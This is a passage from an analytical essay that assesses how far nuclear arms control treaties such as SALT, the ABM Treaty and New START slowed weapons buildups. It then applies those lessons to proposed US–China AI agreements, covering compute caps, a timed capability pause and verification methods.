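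Kreps and colleagues support their case for a treaty effect by comparing New START with Bush's Moscow Treaty of 2002. The two had broadly similar limits, but the Moscow Treaty passed the Senate unanimously and with no new weapons money. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because by the time of New START, Russia had invaded Georgia and Republicans and Democrats had grown further apart. New START also had new inspection rules for senators to examine.

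The 2010 plan paid to maintain warheads and to begin replacing missiles, submarines and bombers that were wearing out, mostly at the levels New START allowed. It did not increase the number of deployed weapons. By 2025 the Congressional Budget Office expected nuclear forces to cost $946 billion over the following ten years, far more than anyone had promised Kyl. Most of the increase in cost came long after the vote, so the treaty cannot explain much of it.

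### Did agreements lull the United States?

Critics of arms control have often made the opposite complaint, that treaties lull the public and Congress into spending too little. The Joint Chiefs thought this had happened after SALT I, and told Brown in 1979 that "exaggerated expectations" of the talks had contributed to complacency.

*Superpower Arms Control* (Carnesale and Haass, 1987) checked common beliefs about arms control against the history of past negotiations, including the belief that American defence efforts slackened after agreements. A notice in *Foreign Affairs* summarised the book's finding on that point as "quite the contrary". The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which commissioned the book, had an interest in a finding that treaties did no harm, though its director at the time, Kenneth Adelman, was sceptical of arms control.

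Opinion polls give a rough check on the Chiefs' complaint. *Changes in Public Support for U.S. Military Spending* (Kriesberg and Klein, 1980) reports that the share of Americans who thought the country spent too little on defence rose from 12 percent in 1973 to 30 percent in 1978. If SALT I made the public complacent, the effect wore off while the agreement's limits were still in place. The United States was just leaving Vietnam in 1973, which is another explanation for the low figure that year.

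Trachtenberg (2021), in *Overselling and Underperforming*, agrees that arms control agreements did not reduce military spending, and notes that presidents told the Senate that SALT I, SALT II and New START were safe only if modernisation went ahead. But he argues that the United States then "often failed to modernize" the forces it kept, and delayed replacing its missiles, submarines and bombers until they were all wearing out together. A speaker in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Proceedings September 2025* (2025) blames decades of arms control for a shortage of weapons and of the factories to build them.

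To support Trachtenberg's claim, one has to compare each promise with what the government delivered. The programmes tied to treaties give a mixed record.

| Programme | Agreement | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trident submarine | SALT I | first boat in 1978 | first boat in 1981, 18 in all |
| B-1 bomber | SALT I | 244 aircraft | cancelled in 1977, revived in 1981, 100 built |
| Sea-launched cruise missile | SALT I | development money | in service from 1984 |
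| MX | SALT II | 200 missiles | 50 missiles |
| Plutonium laboratory, Los Alamos | New START | new building | postponed in 2012, later cancelled |

The table supports the complaint that presidents and Congress delivered late or in smaller numbers, but it does not show that the treaties were to blame. Carter cancelled the B-1 two years before SALT II, partly because cruise missiles on older bombers could do the same job. The MX programme shrank because nobody could find an acceptable way to base the missile. Rising costs and limits on the whole federal budget stopped the Los Alamos laboratory project.

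To blame a treaty for these failures, Trachtenberg would need evidence that Congress or a president cited it as the reason to spend less. Showing that treaties increased spending would require a budget plan from before the talks that was lower than the one that followed.

A treaty may help to start a new weapon, as SALT I probably did with the cruise missile, while a later government may cut or delay another weapon that its predecessor promised in return for votes. The same programme can also be helped and later cut. The debate over SALT II helped the MX win approval at full scale in 1979, but Congress later cut the force to a quarter of the planned size.

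### Added, earlier or already planned

Trident was already planned, and SALT I made it easier to justify politically. SALT II probably affected the timing of the MX decision and perhaps the size of the missile. The 2010 bargain increased and sped up funding for weapons the United States already had. The sea-launched cruise missile is the only one of these programmes that might not have existed without the talks.

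Even on the least favourable assumptions, the talks added few warheads compared with the size of the arsenals. If the United States would have had neither the nuclear Tomahawk at sea nor the MX without the talks, then the talks added about 350 warheads of each kind. The total of 700 is under 6 percent of the American strategic warheads deployed in 1986, but it is more than the 400 or so warheads that SALT II's launcher ceiling may have removed from Soviet ICBMs. For the SALT years, the weapons funded to win support at home could therefore have cancelled much of what the ceilings achieved. More realistically, the MX would have gone ahead in some form without the talks, so the talks probably added a few hundred warheads, mostly on cruise missiles that President George H. W. Bush took off American ships and submarines after 1991.

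## Which standard of success to apply, and what it asks of AI agreements

The previous sections measured each treaty's success by the number of weapons it kept from being deployed. By that measure, SALT I achieved little apart from its effect on some Soviet submarines, and the ABM Treaty stopped at most a few hundred American interceptors. But many of the negotiators had other aims, such as making war less likely, and a treaty that hardly changed the numbers may still have served those aims. Writers who want international agreements on AI also have to choose a measure of success, and many look to the nuclear record for guidance.

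### Six standards

Six standards recur in arguments about whether a treaty worked:

- Fewer weapons than before: the force shrinks after the signing.
- Fewer weapons than the no-treaty baseline: the treaty effect is positive, even if the force grows.
- Safety and cost: war becomes less likely, would do less damage if it came, and costs less to prepare for.
- Predictability: each government knows roughly what the other will have in five or ten years, so it need not plan for the worst.
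- Groundwork for later cuts: the parties accept inspections, data exchanges and definitions that a stricter treaty can use.
- National advantage: the limits hold back the rival more than one's own side.

The safety-and-cost standard comes from *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin. Gallagher explains in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* that they thought enemies could pursue all three aims through both treaties and informal restraint. Jervis recalls in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* how odd this sounded at the time. Most Americans thought of military strength and disarmament as opposites, and anyone who spoke of shared interests with Moscow risked looking "soft on Communism".

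Schelling and Halperin worried most about a war that neither side wanted. If striking first brings a large advantage, a government that expects war may attack even though it would prefer peace. Its enemy, knowing this, has reason to attack even sooner. The remedy is to give both sides weapons that can survive an attack, and the number of weapons matters much less.

Suppose, for example, that each side has 1,000 warheads on land-based missiles, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy one silo. If every missile carries a single warhead, an attacker that fires everything destroys only 500 of the enemy's missiles and has nothing left. If each side instead has 100 missiles with ten warheads each, the attacker can destroy all 100 with 20 of its own. Cutting both forces to 50 such missiles halves the number of warheads but leaves each side just as vulnerable, because ten missiles could then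 destroy all 50.

The parts of this standard can conflict. A nationwide missile defence might reduce the damage from a war while making a first strike more tempting, which is why Schelling opposed such defences.

Jervis argues that the choice of standard depends on what one thinks causes wars. If fear of surprise attack causes them, both sides should have secure weapons, even if that leaves both populations exposed. If aggressive states cause them, the peaceful state should want its rival's weapons to be vulnerable and its own to be superior. *Strategy and Arms Control* says little about how the two dangers compare. Jervis also notes that the great advances in arms control came when the Soviet Union itself was changing, which supports the view that the nature of states matters more than the design of their missiles.

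Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, doubts that stability was ever the single goal of American policy. In July 1961, President John F. Kennedy read a memo by Schelling on how to use nuclear weapons in a crisis over Berlin. Schelling recommended planning for "a war of nerve, of demonstration, and of bargaining", with a few nuclear strikes meant more to frighten Moscow than to destroy targets. Gavin finds little stabilising in this. The United States had promised to defend a city deep inside East Germany, and that promise was hard to keep if neither side could credibly threaten to start a nuclear war.

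### Schelling's complaint about counting

By 1985 Schelling thought that arms control had "gone off the tracks". In *Foreign Affairs* that winter, he complained that negotiators had shifted their attention from the character of weapons to their numbers. He wrote that hardly anyone gave a convincing reason, apart from saving money, for preferring smaller numbers. He wanted weapons that were "neither susceptible to preemption nor capable of preemption", meaning that they could neither be destroyed in a surprise attack nor carry one out. Michael Krepon, an arms control analyst, quotes the article at length in *What Went Wrong with Arms Control?* (Arms Control Wonk, 2013).

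According to Cameron's *What History Can Teach* (2020), Schelling thought the negotiators had missed the number of warheads available for each target, their accuracy, their speed of delivery and their readiness. These features could make a first strike look possible. The silo example supports his point, since equal totals can be safe or dangerous depending on how many warheads each missile carries.

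Krepon agrees that building weapons to destroy other weapons leads to excess, but defends counting weapons as a measure of success. He argues that outsiders can use the numbers to judge whether the nuclear powers are moving in a safer direction, and that falling numbers help hold together the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons.

Cameron argues instead that American leaders often had a different goal from Schelling's, and used arms control to prevent war by settling political disputes. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere made it much harder for West Germany to build a bomb, which Moscow feared. In return, Moscow could be expected to leave West Berlin alone, and Washington committed itself to keeping a large force in West Germany. New American weapons then reassured allies that the United States would still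 defend them, which gave them less reason to want nuclear weapons of their own. Technical advances that Schelling deplored could therefore have helped prevent war.

On this view, one should also count the countries that never built a bomb. Robert McNamara estimated that as many as seven countries besides West Germany and the existing nuclear powers might build one, though his list included China, which tested a bomb in 1964. But this too is an estimate of what would happen without a treaty, and it may have been as wrong as the forecasts of Soviet missiles.

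Gallagher objects more generally that experts present judgements about stability as technical findings when they rest on political assumptions about what the rival wants and what deters it. Officials under Ronald Reagan also said they wanted stability, but they concluded that the United States needed superior forces because they thought the danger came from aggressive leaders in Moscow. Calculations about silos could not have settled their dispute with Schelling.

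### Six verdicts on the ABM Treaty

The ABM Treaty shows how much a judgment of success depends on the standard used. Schelling called it "not merely the high point but the end point of successful arms control". The table applies each of the six standards to the same facts.

| Standard | Verdict on the ABM Treaty |
|---|---|
| Fewer weapons than before | Failure: the Moscow system later grew from 64 launchers to 100, and long-range warheads multiplied on both sides |
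| Fewer than the no-treaty baseline | Small success: up to about 300 fewer American interceptors, with no clear effect on warheads |
| Safety and cost | Mixed: less reason to fear a first strike and less spending on defences, but populations left exposed |
| Predictability | Success: for 30 years neither side faced a nationwide defence |
| Groundwork for later cuts | Partial success: both accepted monitoring by satellite and a joint commission to discuss doubts |
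| National advantage | Disputed: each side had people who thought it had gained |

The American officials who produced the treaty disagreed in the same way. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Secretary of State William Rogers and the chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, saw missile defence as inherently dangerous and wanted a permanent ban. Defence Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, thought American technology would eventually produce a far better system than the Soviet one. They accepted limits in 1969 because Congress would not pay for a large system and they did not want Moscow to build one alone. When Congress seemed more willing to pay, the Pentagon asked for four American sites to one Soviet site, which Moscow would never have accepted.

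Both groups got something in the final text. The limits had no end date, but the treaty allowed research on new kinds of interceptor, and Pentagon and White House officials insisted on a clause that let either country withdraw. Maurer concludes that one group saw the American withdrawal in 2002 as a betrayal of the treaty, while the other saw it as the treaty's completion. Supporters of disarmament had joined the first group in the 1980s because they thought neither side would make deep cuts in its missiles if it had to overcome a defence.

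START I gives a similar result on a smaller scale. *Arms Control's Enduring Worth*, an article in *Foreign Policy* written as the talks neared their end, put the overall cut at 10 to 20 percent, well short of the advertised 50. But it also pointed to a real cut of 50 percent in Soviet missile warheads, the weapons that worried American planners most. START was therefore modest in its overall cut but much better by Schelling's test, which focuses on the weapons best suited to a first strike.

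No single standard of success settles the matter. Claims that treaties made nuclear war less likely rest on theory, because no such war occurred and its likelihood cannot be observed. Predictability can be measured. American forecasts of Soviet delivery vehicles became much more accurate once intelligence agencies could assume that Moscow would stay within the SALT ceiling. There is also evidence that treaties laid the groundwork for later ones, since START's inspections built on those of the INF Treaty. But a claim that a treaty slowed a buildup requires an estimate of what would have happened without it, and the other standards cannot replace that estimate.

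### The nuclear analogy in AI governance

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that explicitly draw lessons about AI from nuclear weapons or nuclear power. The works fall into four groups: the early years of a new technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and treaties, and domestic safety rules.

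In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. Several of the works trace its failure partly to Soviet suspicion that it would lock in the American lead. An AI agreement that visibly favoured one country would probably fail for the same reason. Toby Ord notes that Soviet spies got into the wartime American bomb project despite its secrecy, and warns that a country leading in AI should not count on having years to work on safety before its rivals catch up.

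The works also describe many ways in which the comparison breaks down:

- Nuclear weapons are one kind of weapon, while AI has uses throughout the economy.
- AI models are software, which is easy to copy and hard to detect.
- Private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments built the bomb.
- AI changes faster than diplomats usually negotiate.
- Governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, while Hiroshima left little doubt about the bomb.

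These differences matter for verification. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe how INF inspectors told the banned SS-20 missile from the similar SS-25 by using a detector to measure the neutrons their warheads emitted. They argue that nobody has a comparable instrument for AI. Researchers who study the inner workings of models cannot yet produce evidence of danger that all experts would accept.

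Hatz thinks the analogy is still useful despite the differences. It is informative to find that an inspection method from the nuclear age would not work on software, and deterrence theory gives analysts precise terms for how the two rivalries differ. Some writers have therefore turned from software to chips, which, like nuclear material, are physical and hard to make. Even that comparison is loose, because chips give off no radiation and a trained model can leak as a copy of its files.

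Hatz also notes that we cannot check any estimate directly against a world without the treaties, because the nuclear age happened only once. Anyone who recommends an AI treaty on the grounds that SALT slowed the nuclear arms race is relying on a no-treaty baseline that historians still dispute.

### A cap on computing power

Many proposals would limit compute, the computing power that goes into an AI model. They would typically cap the arithmetic operations in a training run, the long calculation that produces a model. Governments have already used such thresholds. In 2023 President Joe Biden ordered companies to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations, but Donald Trump revoked the rule in 2025.

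A compute cap has the same weakness as the SALT launcher limits. Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*, an essay from the Reagan years, finds the flaw of SALT II in its counting of delivery vehicles just as warheads were becoming more numerous and more accurate. In AI, the quantity that multiplies is what each operation achieves. Researchers keep finding better training methods, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model. If the cap is *C* operations and methods become *g* times as efficient each year, then after *t* years

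effective compute = C × gᵗ

Effective compute here means the number of operations that would have given the same result with the methods of the day the parties signed.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), from the research group Epoch AI, gives a widely used estimate of *g*. It compared more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, with a likely range of five to 14 months. That makes *g* about 2.8, with a range from 1.8 to 5.3. The estimate may be too low now that AI systems help with the research.

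| Compute needed halves every | *g* | Effective compute after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 | 1.8 × C | 6 × C | 20 × C |
| 8 months | 2.8 | 2.8 × C | 23 × C | 181 × C |
| 5 months | 5.3 | 5.3 × C | 147 × C | 4,096 × C |

On the middle estimate, the computation needed to train a model of a given capability halves every eight months. After three years, a company that obeyed a cap of 10²⁶ operations could therefore train a model that would have needed 2.3 × 10²⁷ at the start. The number of warheads on American missile launchers grew about 4.3-fold between 1969 and 1978, while the number of launchers stayed the same. Training efficiency would grow 4.3-fold in 17 months.

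The cap could still have a large effect compared with the no-treaty baseline. Suppose the largest training runs would have quadrupled in size every year without it. After three years they would be 64 times as large, and better methods would raise their effective compute to about 1,450 times its starting value, compared with 23 times under the cap. The cap would fail if success means less compute than before, but succeed if it means less than the baseline, as can happen with a launcher limit.

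The result also depends on what the cap covers. If it covers only single training runs, companies can still use their other chips for experiments that improve their methods. A cap on a country's total stock of chips would slow those experiments too. Companies can also improve a model after its main training run, or let it use more computing power when it answers questions. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that an agreement may eventually have to cover both. They count progress in algorithms and training runs spread over many data centres among the core difficulties of verification.

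### A pause that runs out of time

An agreement could instead freeze the capability of AI models and let the number of chips grow. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examines this approach in *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026). Gan's example is Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under Plan A, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race towards superintelligence, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume it in 2040.

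The paper's argument concerns how long each country would have to react if the other cheated. It goes step by step:

1. The follower starts six months behind. It makes most of its progress by learning from the leader, and this source dries up as the gap closes. If the leader stops, the follower therefore needs 12 months to catch up.
2. Both countries pause, but their stock of compute doubles every six months.
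3. A country that starts cheating later has more chips to cheat with. After one year of the pause, the follower could catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years in 5.7.
4. The less time there is to react, the more often inspectors must look, and the more inspection costs.
5. At some point inspection costs more than either country gains from the pause, and the agreement collapses.

To put a date on the collapse, Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 for a mutual pause, 1.0 for an open race and 3.2 for cheating without a timely discovery. A cheat who is discovered in time ends up in the race. If the chance of discovery is *P*, cheating is worth

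1.0 × P + 3.2 × (1 − P)

This equals 2.5 when *P* is about 0.32, so inspectors need to catch only about a third of cheats in time. Discoveries occur at random at a rate of *m* a month, so the chance of at least one within *w* months is 1 − e^(−mw). For that chance to reach 0.32, *m* must be at least 0.383 divided by *w*.

Inspection at rate *m* lowers each country's payoff by 27 × *m*. A country gains 1.5 from the pause compared with a race, so it will accept a rate of at most 1.5 / 27, or 0.056 a month. Together, the two conditions mean the pause needs a reaction time of at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9.

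| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspection costs twice as much | Fails from the start |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower six months behind but with equal compute | Fails from the start |

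These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of inspection for illustration and says there is no evidence to guide some of them. The dates also depend on treating a temporary lead as decisive. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first month overtakes the frozen leader, but once the leader restarts, it still reaches the highest capability level first. If only the final winner matters, the follower gains much less from cheating.

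An agreement may also be weakest when the risk of catastrophe is greatest. Gan takes the starting figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and does not present them as estimates. In the resulting scenario, a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. A leader facing that risk would rather let the follower cheat than restart the race, so its threat to restart is not credible until after about six months of safety research. With the original cost of inspection, the pause then holds only until month 10.4.

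These doubts do not affect the general point, which does not depend on the payoffs. During the pause, the gap between the two countries stays the same while the time to react shrinks, so an observer who watched only the gap would see nothing wrong. In Gan's model, reaction time shrinks only because compute grows, so a pause that also froze the stock of chips would keep it constant. Each type of agreement would help limit what the other allows, since methods can still improve under a compute cap and chips can still accumulate under a capability pause.

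### What a fair test would need

Analysts could judge an AI agreement far better than anyone can now judge SALT, but only if the parties prepare before they sign. The nuclear record suggests four requirements:

- A forecast on file before the terms are known. The American forecasts that already assumed the SALT ceiling made poor baselines. For AI, the best material is in company plans, such as chip orders and contracts for data centres. Companies could deposit these with a trusted body, which would keep them sealed for some years.
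- A range of forecasts instead of one number. For the Soviet ICBM force of 1985, different baselines gave treaty effects from zero to almost 8,000 warheads. The forecasts should also distinguish a world in which talks never began from one in which they collapsed.
- Measures of what the agreement leaves free. Under a compute cap, these would include training efficiency, experiments, and the compute that models use after training. Under a capability pause, they would include the number of chips.
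- Data that inspectors can supply. A forecast of "AI capability" is useless if nobody can measure it in the same way on both sides.

An example shows how these work together. Suppose the forecasts on file say that the largest training runs would have doubled or quadrupled every year, and the agreement holds them level. After three years the runs are between 8 and 64 times smaller than forecast. Now suppose the cap led companies to work harder on better methods, so that efficiency grew 5.3-fold a year instead of the forecast 2.8-fold. Effective compute is then only 1.2 to 10 times smaller than forecast. At the lower end, substitution has cancelled almost the whole effect, and someone who measured only the size of training runs would miss this.

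The faster improvement in methods might also have happened without the cap. Testing whether the cap caused it would require comparisons, for example with companies or countries outside the agreement, and these raise the same problems as comparing China with Russia under the INF Treaty.

### How current proposals compare

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe how inspectors might gather such data. They consider rules on activities that use thousands of advanced chips for months, and identify six sources of evidence:

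- security features built into chips, which could log what a chip does
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use, to check that declared work accounts for all the computing
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Governments could use the last three almost immediately, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. The other three need years of development, and until then a cheater could probably evade them. Scher and Thiergart add the low-tech option of sending inspectors to count chips and install cameras.

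The table compares four proposals by what they would limit and what evidence they would produce.

| Proposal | What it limits | What it leaves free | Evidence it would produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, as Gan describes it | Capability of the most advanced models, 2035 to 2040 | Number of chips, safety research | Declared compute, chip counts, audits of data centres |
| Training cap, as Scher and Thiergart describe it | Operations in one training run | Better methods, work after training | Chip locations, records of computing time |
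| Tests before release, an example from Baker and colleagues | Wide release of models judged too dangerous | Training and private use | Test results, and proof of which model the testers examined |
| Confidence-building measures, which Fujimoto and Benz discuss | Nothing | Everything | Voluntary information about military AI |

Inspection can show what a country has but not what it would have had without an agreement, so each of these proposals would need a separate forecast. Gan comes closest to giving results as a range, showing how the end date changes with each assumption. Plan A would produce the most evidence and require the most access. Tests before release would limit the danger more directly than a count of operations, but a country could keep training stronger models for its own government in the meantime. A compute cap is easier to measure, but Baker and colleagues caution that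 a verified technical rule may still fail to achieve its purpose. Inspectors could prove that a model used fewer than a set number of operations without anyone knowing whether it is safe.

No agreement between the United States and China yet makes such a test possible. In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement came with no inspections, and it probably changed little on the American side because the United States had already adopted that policy in 2022. In November 2026 Gan still wrote about a limit on the most advanced AI as something for the two countries to negotiate. Baker and colleagues report that legislators and officials in both countries have backed away from stricter domestic rules, partly because they fear falling behind the other country.

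### Agreements that slow nothing

Fujimoto and Benz accept that the time for AI arms control may not have come, because governments are still working out what they want from the technology. They point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without setting limits. Such an agreement would have a treaty effect of zero, but it could still be worth signing by the standards of predictability and groundwork.

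One reason to develop inspection methods early is that most of the technical ones need development and trials before a government could trust them. If two countries start testing them only when they want a limit, the limit has to wait for years while AI advances. Scher and Thiergart think that reliable verification could itself bring about agreements, as it has in the past. As a rough guide to the value, halving the cost of inspection in Gan's example prolongs the pause by almost 13 months, so a modest agreement that only made inspection cheaper could do more for a later pause than a promise of restraint today.

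SALT offers some support. In 1976 Moscow admitted that it was behind in dismantling launchers and then caught up, which showed that two enemies could settle a question of compliance without a crisis. But no one has shown that the INF Treaty and START would have failed without that experience, and Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power explains both treaties at least as well.

A weak agreement, however, can make a race seem acceptable. Schelling complained that negotiations often seemed to be "driving the arms race", and American officials did use the talks to win money for new weapons. A government could sign an AI agreement that sets no limits and tell its critics that it had dealt with the danger. Companies might treat a cap as a target, as Moscow may have done when it stopped two short of SALT II's ceiling on MIRVed ICBMs.

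Inspection also has risks. Baker and colleagues warn that it could expose trade secrets, hold back useful research and concentrate power in the hands of whoever runs it. Gan notes a theory that arms control is rare because the openness it needs can endanger a country, a risk that the model leaves out. For example, a government that learned where its rival's chips were would know what to attack.

These objections apply more strongly to some weak agreements than to others. A high ceiling on compute would give companies a target to grow toward and let politicians claim restraint, while inspectors would learn only that everyone was below it. An agreement to count chips, share test results and try out inspection methods, with no ceiling, would be harder to present as restraint. It would also provide data on how fast AI grows without limits, which a later treaty would need for its baseline.
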